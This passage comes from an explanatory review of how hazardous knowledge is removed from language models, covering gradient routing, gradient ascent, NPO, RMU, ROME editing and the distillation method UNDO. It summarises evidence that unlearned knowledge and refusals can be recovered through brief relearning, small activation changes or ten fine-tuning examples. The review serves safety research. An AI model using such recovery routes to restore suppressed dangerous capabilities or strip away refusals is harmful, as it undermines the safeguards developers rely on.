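In December 2025, before GRAM, Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which they used for the biology experiment described earlier. SGTM reserves existing parts of the network instead of adding modules. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, they set aside 64 of the 4,096 MLP units and one of the 32 attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

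- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters learn.
- On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the model practises working without them.
- On the remaining articles, which may contain unnoticed biology, the whole model runs and learns as usual.

The original version of gradient routing blocks the learning signal as it travels back through the network, which also alters what earlier layers learn. SGTM lets the signal pass and cancels only the final changes to the protected weights. This made a big difference on Wikipedia, where the original version finished training with about the same losses that a model trained without biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through its run.

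SGTM's isolation made the model worse at general and related subjects, as the earlier table showed. It also made the model worse at biology before ablation, with a compute penalty of 85%, so the full model would be of little use to trusted biologists if a developer gave them access. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more units and let biology articles update some of the shared weights, the biology penalty before ablation fell to 30% and the model was no longer worse at general subjects. With these changes, the biology penalty after ablation was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering out biology articles.

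SGTM's resistance to labelling errors is easiest to see in an experiment with two languages. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the researchers tested only models with 8 to 64 million parameters. Spanish and English share far fewer words than biology and medicine do, so they should be unusually easy to separate.

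They also measured how strongly each text would change each part of the network if nothing were blocked. Spanish stories mainly affected the reserved parameters, which supports the absorption explanation. But both languages affected the other parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

With strict isolation on Wikipedia, the ablated model did worse on biology than the filtered model, which was trained without biology articles. The penalty was 99% rather than 95%, which could again mean either more thorough removal or damage. To find out, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned both models on biology, using a filtered model whose training they had stopped early so that both started with the same general loss. The ablated model recovered faster at first, then followed nearly the same path as the filtered one. They infer that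 some of the knowledge was only superficially erased, but for most of the gap, the ablated model behaved as if it had never learned the material.

### Overlap, loss and later training

Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap heavily. Cloud and colleagues make the same point about biology, since much of the knowledge a weapon-maker needs is ordinary biology. They hope routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering would remove, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm related ones.

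Most of the evidence also comes from measuring loss on text. Loss usually predicts how well a model does on practical tasks, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may give an incomplete picture. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. A core that predicts general text almost perfectly could still have lost something that matters only when it has to solve a problem.

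Roland and colleagues also don't know what happens when a developer later trains a GRAM model to follow instructions or applies reinforcement learning to it. They think this could strengthen or weaken the separation. For example, if the modules stayed on throughout that training, the core might come to depend on them, as it did in the stories experiment when it never ran alone.

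## The view that removing knowledge harms what lies near it: unlearning and editing

Filtering and gradient routing help only developers who plan for them before pretraining. To remove knowledge from a finished model, a developer must change weights that also hold everything else it has learned, and many researchers expect this to damage some of that other knowledge.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2024) gives the reasoning behind this view. A language model stores much of its factual knowledge in its MLP layers, where one pattern of activations (a key) retrieves another (a value). Facts share parameters, and even unrelated facts can use overlapping patterns of activations (superposition). The activations for related concepts also form shapes, which help the model combine facts it has learned. In Llama 3.1, for example, the activations for the twelve months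 lie roughly in a ring. An update that changes how the model represents one fact therefore also changes how it represents others that rely on the same weights, and may distort the shape they form together.

If this view is right, the damage should be worst for knowledge closest to the target. It should also depend on how strongly a method suppresses the target and on whether it does anything to preserve the rest of the model. The three best-known unlearning methods differ in both respects.

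### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, in the hope of reversing what the model learned there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimise as

L = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. The reversal is only approximate, because other texts have adjusted the same weights in the meantime.

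This objective has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from one in a million to one in a billion improves the objective as much as cutting it from one in two to one in two thousand. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the gradient stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the answer. Each further step moves the weights, which other knowledge also depends on, by about the same amount, so the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps.

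Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. They used a statistical test to check whether the model behaved like one fine-tuned without those authors. When the target was two authors, gradient ascent came closest to that model at the sixth step. After that it moved rapidly away, and its general performance collapsed too. Models unlearned this way tend to repeat words or write gibberish. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

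### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow this runaway movement. Its loss compares the current model π with the original model π₀:

L = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β)

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Once the model gives the answer a much lower probability than the original did, the term inside the logarithm is close to 1, the loss is close to zero, and little remains to gain. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

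w = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

When β is 1, w starts at 1 because π equals π₀, so NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's. w drops to 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. With β close to zero, w stays near 1 for much longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent. In the simple classifier, the distance from the original model under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

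Developers usually add a retain loss, meaning they also train the model normally on the retain set. With it, NPO was the only method compared that made the model convincingly forget a tenth of the invented authors while keeping most of its general performance. A moderate retain loss even improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model writes fluent answers with the wrong details, much as a model never trained on those authors would.

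NPO can still affect text beyond what the model should forget, because it lowers the probability of every token in an answer, and most of those tokens are ordinary words. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that should forget that John Doe is a carpenter. NPO makes "carpenter" less likely after a question about his job, but the word should remain just as likely in a text about furniture.

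They checked this on 100 passages from Wikipedia, looking only at tokens that also occurred in the forget set. Compared with the reference model for this task, which was fine-tuned on the retain set alone, NPO lowered the probability of these tokens by 0.12 on average, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. The difference is therefore collateral damage.

### Pushing activations in a random direction

RMU, which replaced the activations on hazardous text in some of the models described earlier, leaves output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal state. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP questions. Its loss has two parts:

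L = average over forget texts of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

h(x) is the activations at one chosen layer, h₀(x) is the original model's activations at the same layer, and u is a random direction. c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight the retain texts get. The first term pushes the activations for every forget text toward the same random point, and the second keeps the activations for the retain texts close to the original model's.

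An early version, called CUT, added a more meaningful direction to the original activations. Li and colleagues computed this direction by taking the activations for a prompt describing a novice in, say, penetration testing and subtracting those for a prompt describing an expert. CUT needed to change the weights in only three layers. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An older method that includes gradient ascent left biology accuracy at 59.5% but cut MMLU to 45.2%. On the 34-billion-parameter Yi model, CUT lowered MMLU more, from 72.9% to 69.0%.

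One weakness of these methods is that the retain term protects only what the retain set contains. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to use as the retain set, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because a retain set too similar to the forget set can teach the model the unlearned material again. With Wikipedia text, the retain term does little to protect the model's knowledge of neighbouring biology.

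The other weak point is specific to the random push. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for ignoring which features of the activations carry the hazardous knowledge. A virology text also activates the features the model uses for cell biology and scientific English. RMU pushes all of these activations towards the same random point, and may also push the activations of harmless texts that share those features.

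### How damage falls off with distance

These mechanisms explain why damage could spread, but not how far. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured this by repeating the same unlearning procedure on many targets. They sorted Wikipedia passages by similarity into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions.

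After each run they compared the model's perplexity with the original's on three kinds of passage: the forget set itself, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics. To compare damage across runs, they define a collateral damage ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the evaluation passages) / log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget set)

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so ρ is the rise in loss on the other passages divided by the rise on the target. A ratio of 0 means unlearning raised the loss only on the target. A ratio of 1 means it raised the loss equally on both, and a ratio above 1 means it raised the loss more on the other passages.

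The table gives the results for Llama under gradient ascent. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions based on the passages, which the model answered without seeing the text. Su and colleagues calculate ρ for each pair of forget set and evaluation set. The values here use the average perplexities, so they are only an illustration.

| Passages | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Rise in loss per token | ρ, from the averages | Drop in accuracy (points) |
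|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1.65 | 1 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 2.9 |

The damage declines with distance from the target, but slowly. Loss on passages about unrelated subjects rose more than half as much as loss on the target. The average damage followed the same order for both models and all three algorithms, which is good support for the view that nearby knowledge is harmed most. But every topic was damaged, which suggests that this view understates the problem for a method as crude as gradient ascent.

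Perplexity on other topics more than doubled, but the model's question-answering accuracy on those topics fell by only 2.9 points. A model can become much less sure of the wording of a passage and still pick the right answer from a list. Su and colleagues ran this check only for Llama with gradient ascent, so we don't know how well perplexity tracks lost knowledge in the other runs.

All these comparisons are with the original model, not a reference model. This hardly matters for forget sets this small, because leaving 50 passages out of pretraining would barely change what a model knows about other Wikipedia articles. Nearly all of the loss outside the forget set is therefore damage. Part of the rise on the forget set may also be damage, because a model that had never read those passages could still predict much of their wording from similar ones.

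The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. On Qwen, gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied it by 1.05 to 1.65 across the two models. NPO and UNDIAL did less harm elsewhere partly because they changed their target less, and a 5% rise in perplexity is hardly forgetting. Dividing by the rise on the target, as ρ does, keeps a weak method from looking precise.

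### Predicting damage before unlearning

The damage also varied between forget sets under identical settings, so Su and colleagues tried to predict it in advance. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set by 80 features that can be computed without running the unlearning, such as document length, variety of words and similarity in meaning. They then trained standard regression models to predict ρ from these features and tested them on topics left out of the training.

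The best regression model for each combination of language model and algorithm explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in ρ on the left-out topics. The most informative feature was the distance between the centres of the forget set and the evaluation set. To measure it, a small separate model turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Damage was smaller when the centres were further apart. Forget sets of long, similar documents tended to do more harm. The evaluation set's own properties mattered less than its relation to the forget set.

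The separate model doesn't use the weights of Llama or Qwen. If the similarity it measures predicts damage in those models, the overlap probably comes at least partly from the subject matter itself, rather than just from how one model happened to store it. A developer could use such predictions to decide which subjects to add to the retain set.

The strength of the prediction is less certain than these figures suggest. For UNDIAL on Llama, Su and colleagues report a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another. They also didn't test RMU, which may spread damage differently because it changes activations directly.

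### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing is the narrowest kind of targeted training. If changing a single fact disturbs other knowledge, shared storage must be a serious obstacle.

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the name so that the model usually failed to answer "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers at the last token of the name did much to bring back the answer, and MLP blocks accounted for most of the effect. They inferred that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject and that changing one matrix in one of these layers should be enough to change a fact.

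To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key k\*, the pattern of activations inside the MLP when the model reads the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several random beginnings.
2. It searches for a value v\*, an output of the MLP that makes the model answer "Paris" but leaves its predictions after "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged.
3. It changes the matrix W so that k\* now produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

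The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k. The output for k changes by s(v\* − Wk\*), where

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

For the Space Needle itself, s is 1 and the edit takes full effect, while a key with no overlap after the adjustment by C has an s of 0 and its output doesn't change. If another Seattle landmark's key has an s of 0.1, its output shifts a tenth as much towards Paris. One such shift is usually too small to change an answer, but the shifts from many edits can add up.

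Meng and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested whether GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer for nearby subjects, such as other places in Seattle, before and after an edit. It did so in 78.1% of cases before and 75.4% after. Its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts was 24.2% both times, but they warn that such facts are a poor measure of damage because an edit is most likely to spread to neighbouring subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer cut the score on nearby subjects much further, to 40.4%.

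By 2024, other researchers had found more serious harm than a loss of under three points from one edit. According to Nishi and colleagues, Gupta and others showed that edited models forget unrelated facts, and Gu and others showed that editing can weaken reasoning as well as recall. The decline was easiest to detect after many successive edits.

### Representation shattering

To find out why such small changes did so much damage, Nishi and colleagues built an artificial world in which they knew every fact. The world is like a round table of 2,048 guests with three different seating plans. Each fact states who sits up to four places to the left or right of a guest under one of the plans. The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of these facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of them, depending on the plan, and also inferred facts missing from its training data, such as who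 sits two places from a guest's neighbour. Its activations for the guests formed rings that matched the seating plans.

They then used ROME to change who sits beside a guest under one plan. The edit should have left the other two plans unchanged, and the editing method used facts from one of them as a retain set. The table gives the average change in recall for that protected plan. Distance is the number of seats between the true neighbour and the new one.

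| Distance of the edit | Change in recall, protected plan (points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

R measures how much an edit rearranges the model's representation. Nishi and colleagues calculate the distance between each pair of guests' activations, once before the edit and once after. They then divide the overall size of the changes in these distances by the overall size of the original distances. If the distances don't change, R is 0. At high values of R the rings break down, which they call "representation shattering".

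Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average under all three plans. Among these corrections, R explained about 90% of the variation in how much accuracy fell. The edits that left the rings intact did the least damage.

R is an imperfect measure of disorder because a high value can reflect stretching as well as breakage. If an edit doubled every distance, the ring would keep its shape but R would be 1. Pictures of the activations support the breakage interpretation, since the rings visibly break in the worst cases. Nishi and colleagues call the evidence that shattering causes the loss compelling, but they do not claim a formal proof.

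The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that harm stays near the target. Damage was about as great under the two unedited seating plans as under the edited one. It depended more on how far the edit moved a fact than on how closely other facts were related to it. A two-layer network has little room to store knowledge, so its plans may share nearly all their parameters, whereas a large model has more room to keep subjects separate.

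The effect was milder in a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert several facts at once, to give it 36 false facts about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually declined, but the model did not collapse.

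Newer editors have not clearly solved this. In the seating-plan experiments, Nishi and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, a 2024 method meant to protect existing knowledge, and the distortion again grew with the distance of the edit. They think developers may have to stop locating a fact and overwriting it in place. One alternative is to store the new fact in a document that the model can retrieve, which leaves its weights unchanged. Another, from 2025, is to fine-tune the model on many synthetic documents that treat the new fact as true. This may adjust related facts together, but it also changes more of the model.

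### Methods that limit the spread

Defenders of unlearning reply that the worst results come from crude methods and that better ones do little harm. One example is partial model collapse, a method from Scholten and colleagues that never trains on the answers to be removed. For each question in the forget set, the model writes several answers of its own. The method picks one, favouring those that differ most from what the model originally said, and trains the model to give it, alongside ordinary training on the retain set. After enough rounds, the model is unlikely to give its original answer.

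Partial model collapse only makes likely answers likelier, so it should not lower the probability of the word "carpenter" everywhere. On the Wikipedia passages where NPO had lowered token probabilities by 0.12, the changes from partial model collapse averaged zero and varied little. Scholten and colleagues also found minimal effects on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. The model does show considerable loss midway through the process, but it recovers quickly. Its answers to the forgotten questions can be refusals, inventions or gibberish.

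Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, attack the overlap itself. Their method, CLReg, adds a term to an existing unlearning loss. For each forget text f, it takes a paraphrase f⁺ and a retain text r and adds

−2τ log σ((s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r)) / τ)

where s is the similarity between the activations for two texts, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ controls how sharply the term reacts. Training lowers this term by making the forget text's activations more like those of its paraphrase and less like those of the retain text. The forget set gathers into a cluster of its own, which the unlearning can then alter with less effect on the rest.

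The gains were largest with repeated unlearning. Tang and Khanna used SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, to make a model forget sets of news articles in four successive requests. Over the four requests, the model lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge without CLReg and 3.0% with it, though with CLReg each new round of forgetting also became weaker. Of 13 measures of general ability and alignment, eight improved and none fell by more than 0.037.

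Another of their experiments helps identify the cause of the damage. They first used CLReg to separate the two sets of activations without trying to unlearn anything, then dropped CLReg and ran ordinary SimNPO on the result. On a combined score for forgetting and general performance, this model reached 0.771, compared with 0.734 for a model trained with SimNPO alone for the same number of passes through the data. This improvement is what we would expect if overlap makes unlearning harmful. The result supports the view's reasoning but weakens its pessimistic conclusion, because a developer can apparently reduce the overlap before removing anything.

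In a single round of unlearning on the news articles, adding CLReg to SimNPO raised the forgetting score from 0.45 to 0.88 but lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.48 to 0.42, so the better combined score came entirely from more forgetting. At full strength, CLReg also made the model's writing less coherent, but this effect disappeared when Tang and Khanna reduced its weight to 0.3.

Most of this evidence comes from easy targets. The model learned about TOFU's invented authors during a short round of fine-tuning, and nothing else it knows depends on them. Hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining and has had far longer to become entangled with ordinary science. Tang and Khanna also tested CLReg on such a target, the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. It improved all five methods they paired it with, but the best combination scored 0.674, slightly below the 0.677 that RMU reached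 alone.

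## The view that later training hides a capability and leaves it in place

A model trained to unlearn a subject may score no better than guessing on it and still retain nearly everything it knew. Many researchers think this is the usual result. In their view, training after pretraining mostly changes when a model uses a capability, so unlearning suppresses the capability without removing it or damaging the model. A little more training, or sometimes just a different question, brings the capability back.

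Training a model to refuse is the simplest case, because the model keeps the ability it refuses to use. A similar argument applies to unlearning. Suppose a model works out an answer in its middle layers and turns it into words in the last few. Gradient ascent only trains the model to make the answer less probable, and a small change to the last layers does that as well as deleting the knowledge would. The change can also take very little training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed a capability almost completely with labelled data amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

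Jain and colleagues based their image of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper on a 2023 study of models fine-tuned on artificial, rule-based tasks. Later researchers have looked for the same pattern after unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was made to forget people's postcodes. It answered questions about them with nonsense, so it looked damaged and got a perfect score for forgetting, but the researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes from the scores it computed for possible next tokens.

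Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic researchers examined 23 models after unlearning meant to remove cybersecurity knowledge. Standard tests suggested that the knowledge was almost gone, but 14 of the models still assigned the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most questions they could once answer. The researchers partly restored the knowledge by changing the activity of a few dozen of about 460,000 artificial neurons, a change so small that it can hardly have taught a model cybersecurity. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it in a form that this comparison doesn't detect.

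### Telling recovery from fresh learning

A relearning test gives a model a small, fixed amount of further training and measures how much of the missing capability returns. If it returns much faster than a model without it could learn it, the capability was probably still present before the test. But the further training can also teach the model something new. For example, a model trained on the answers to a set of questions can repeat them whether or not it could answer the questions before.

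A capable model learns most things quickly, so fast learning is weak evidence that a capability was still in place unless it is compared with a model that never had the capability. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models had never trained on viral sequences, yet they also caught up with little training.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, get around this by testing a model on facts that the retraining never mentions. Their test has four steps:

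1. They choose facts that are independent of each other, so that knowing all but one of them is no help in guessing the last. The years of unrelated historical events are an example.
2. They apply unlearning to all of these facts.
3. They retrain the model on some of the facts, a set they call T.
4. They test it on the remaining facts, called V.

If unlearning had removed the facts in V, training on T couldn't restore them. But if the model had only learned a general tendency not to give such answers, training on T could reverse that tendency for V too. So any rise in accuracy on V above chance must come from information still in the weights.

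Deeb and Roger also define removal formally. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the original weights would have been slightly different, but after complete unlearning nobody should be able to tell from the weights which year was right. Accuracy on V is a practical stand-in for this quantity, which nobody can calculate directly for a large model.

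They tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of the WMDP questions with overlapping items taken out. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The main results cover only models whose accuracy on retained subjects fell by no more than 5%. To measure the outcome, they calculate

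recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%. That is 45.4 of the original model's 55 points above chance, or 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

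Deeb and Roger tested whether these methods fail to remove facts only because they also have to protect the rest of the model. They made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%. Retraining on T still restored much of the accuracy on V, so making RMU stronger had removed few or no additional facts.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many unlearned versions of four models. Models unlearned with the methods that looked best before relearning tended to regain the most accuracy after it. On the chat model Zephyr, RMU had brought accuracy on the forget set close to chance, and relearning raised it by 28 points. Versions that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing, which is the expected result if the test measures recovery.

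### When the facts came from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got different results with their fourth set of facts, random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% is about what we would expect if the birth years were no longer in the model.

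They originally reported recovery here too. Roger explains in a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post about the paper, that a reviewer noticed names appearing twice with different birthdays. After they fixed the dataset, unlearning did seem to have removed the information.

The exception fits the wrapper idea, since later training could remove a thin layer of fine-tuned knowledge. It also supports the suspicion that TOFU's invented authors are easy to unlearn. Deeb and Roger caution that they tried only one dataset of this kind.

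Even invented facts don't always disappear after unlearning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, tested a Llama model with adversarial questions about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Without unlearning, 87.5% of the model's responses leaked targeted information. After unlearning that scored well on standard tests, between 72.8% and 84.3% still did.

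A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to construct a hard case by training a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test can detect at least some selective hiding.

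Skills are a bigger problem for this design because practice on one part of programming helps with the rest, so programming can't be divided into independent halves. The alternative is to compare how quickly the altered model relearns with how quickly a reference model learns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO relearned the material rapidly. The paper's proposed method slowed relearning, but the material still came back faster than a model retrained without the data learned it.

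### Representations before unlearning, after it and after relearning

If a capability is only suppressed, the model's internal representations should also survive. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a brief relearning phase. For each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most and measured how far the altered model's activations had drifted in the plane of those directions. They then averaged the drift over all layers.

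After a single unlearning request, the main directions of activation in the 6-billion-parameter Yi model stayed almost the same in every layer. Relearning undid the small shifts near the beginning and end of the network.

Repeated requests had much larger effects. The table shows Yi after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent at three learning rates, with accuracy in per cent. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set. Relearning used the forget texts.

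| Learning rate (millionths) | Forget set, unlearned → relearned | Retain set, unlearned → relearned | Drift on forget texts, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

The unlearned model looked ruined at all three learning rates, but at the two lower ones it still had most of what it needed. At the highest rate, it had lost even the texts it was meant to keep, and relearning didn't help.

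The retain-set column is the most persuasive part of this evidence because the relearning data did not include the retain texts, so a rise from 6.2% to 65.0% can hardly be fresh learning. Recovery on the forget set is weaker evidence because relearning had just trained the model on those texts again. That may also explain why the forget-set score ended slightly above the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may instead have strengthened features associated with the forgotten data.

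They explain the difference between the rows by how changes to separate layers combine. Consider a toy network of 32 layers that each multiply a number by 1. If unlearning changes every multiplier to 1.01, the output rises by about 37%, close to the 32% that the separate changes add up to. If it changes every multiplier to 1.1, the output is about 21 times as large, compared with the 4.2 times that adding would predict. The effects of small changes roughly add up, and a little training can correct them, but large changes across many layers compound. A small change close to the output can also ruin a model's answers by shifting the final probabilities, even though the earlier layers still work.

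The drift was about ten times as large in the model that did not recover, and it was visible before any relearning. A developer could use it as an early sign of whether knowledge is hidden or lost. Xu and colleagues give no universal threshold because the boundary depends on the method and the task.

### Copying the suppressed model into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that two models can behave alike but differ in their underlying capabilities. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on English alone. They then took a copy of the bilingual model and a network with random weights, and trained both to imitate the reference model's output probabilities, a process called distillation.

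The copy of the bilingual model and the network that started from random weights both learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly on English and Korean text. When Lee and colleagues then trained all three on Korean, the copy learned it quickly, while the randomly initialized network learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened when the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

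This comparison answers the objection that fast relearning only reflects general ability. All three models gave nearly the same outputs, so the copy's faster relearning must have come from something left in its weights. The comparison also shows a limit of unlearning by changing outputs, because the capability remained even when the copy closely imitated the reference model.

Developers who apply unlearning usually have no reference model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the target in a model, then trained a randomly initialised student network on the suppressed model's output probabilities. The student relearned the target much more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

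A capability that is only suppressed in the teacher is closer to absent in the student, because the student learns to copy only the teacher's outputs. With one of the methods, maximising entropy, the teacher assigns about the same probability to every possible next token when given Korean text. The teacher's weights may still encode a good deal of Korean, but the student can learn almost none of it from these outputs.

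How well the student resists relearning depends on how well the capability was suppressed in the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, maximising entropy left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. RMU left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained from that teacher resisted relearning less well.

The drawback is the cost of training a new network. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights partway towards random ones and then uses distillation to repair them:

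θ_new = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the network restarts from random weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.212. A higher α makes relearning slower, but repairing the network then takes more compute.

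In the language and arithmetic experiments, models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO took 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining did, which is still far more than ordinary unlearning takes. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would need little extra compute.

On Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO slowed relearning of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material but also reduced general performance, lowering MMLU by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too briefly, since their distillation data was only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. They expect a developer with more data and compute to do better. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance on this more realistic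 task.

### Side effects that may also be shallow

A low score can mislead about a skill the developer wanted to keep, as well as about the one training targeted. Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that some old skills that seem to be lost during later training are also hidden rather than removed.

Zheng and colleagues give one example that involves a disposition to refuse harmful requests. A Llama 2 chat model scored 100% on a test of refusing such requests, but 0% after fine-tuning on just ten examples. They find it implausible that so little training could cancel out the effect of perhaps 100,000 safety examples. To test this, they tried to recover the lost behaviour using ten harmful instructions paired with refusals written by the earlier model. They also studied models that learned a series of eight tasks, including mathematics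 and code completion.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that brief training on a few old examples can restore a capability lost in later training, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. Kotha and colleagues had earlier found that a different prompt can sometimes restore a lost capability without any training.

Tests for hidden refusals need the same control as tests for hidden facts, which is a model that never had the original training. Ten examples might be enough to teach that model to refuse, so a quick recovery is evidence that safety training was hidden rather than erased only if the control model learns less from the same ten examples.

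A developer should try a short round of repair training before concluding that a side effect is permanent. Even a shallow loss matters to anyone who uses the model before it is repaired, and a model that has stopped refusing is dangerous even if training on ten examples could fix it.

### When the loss is real

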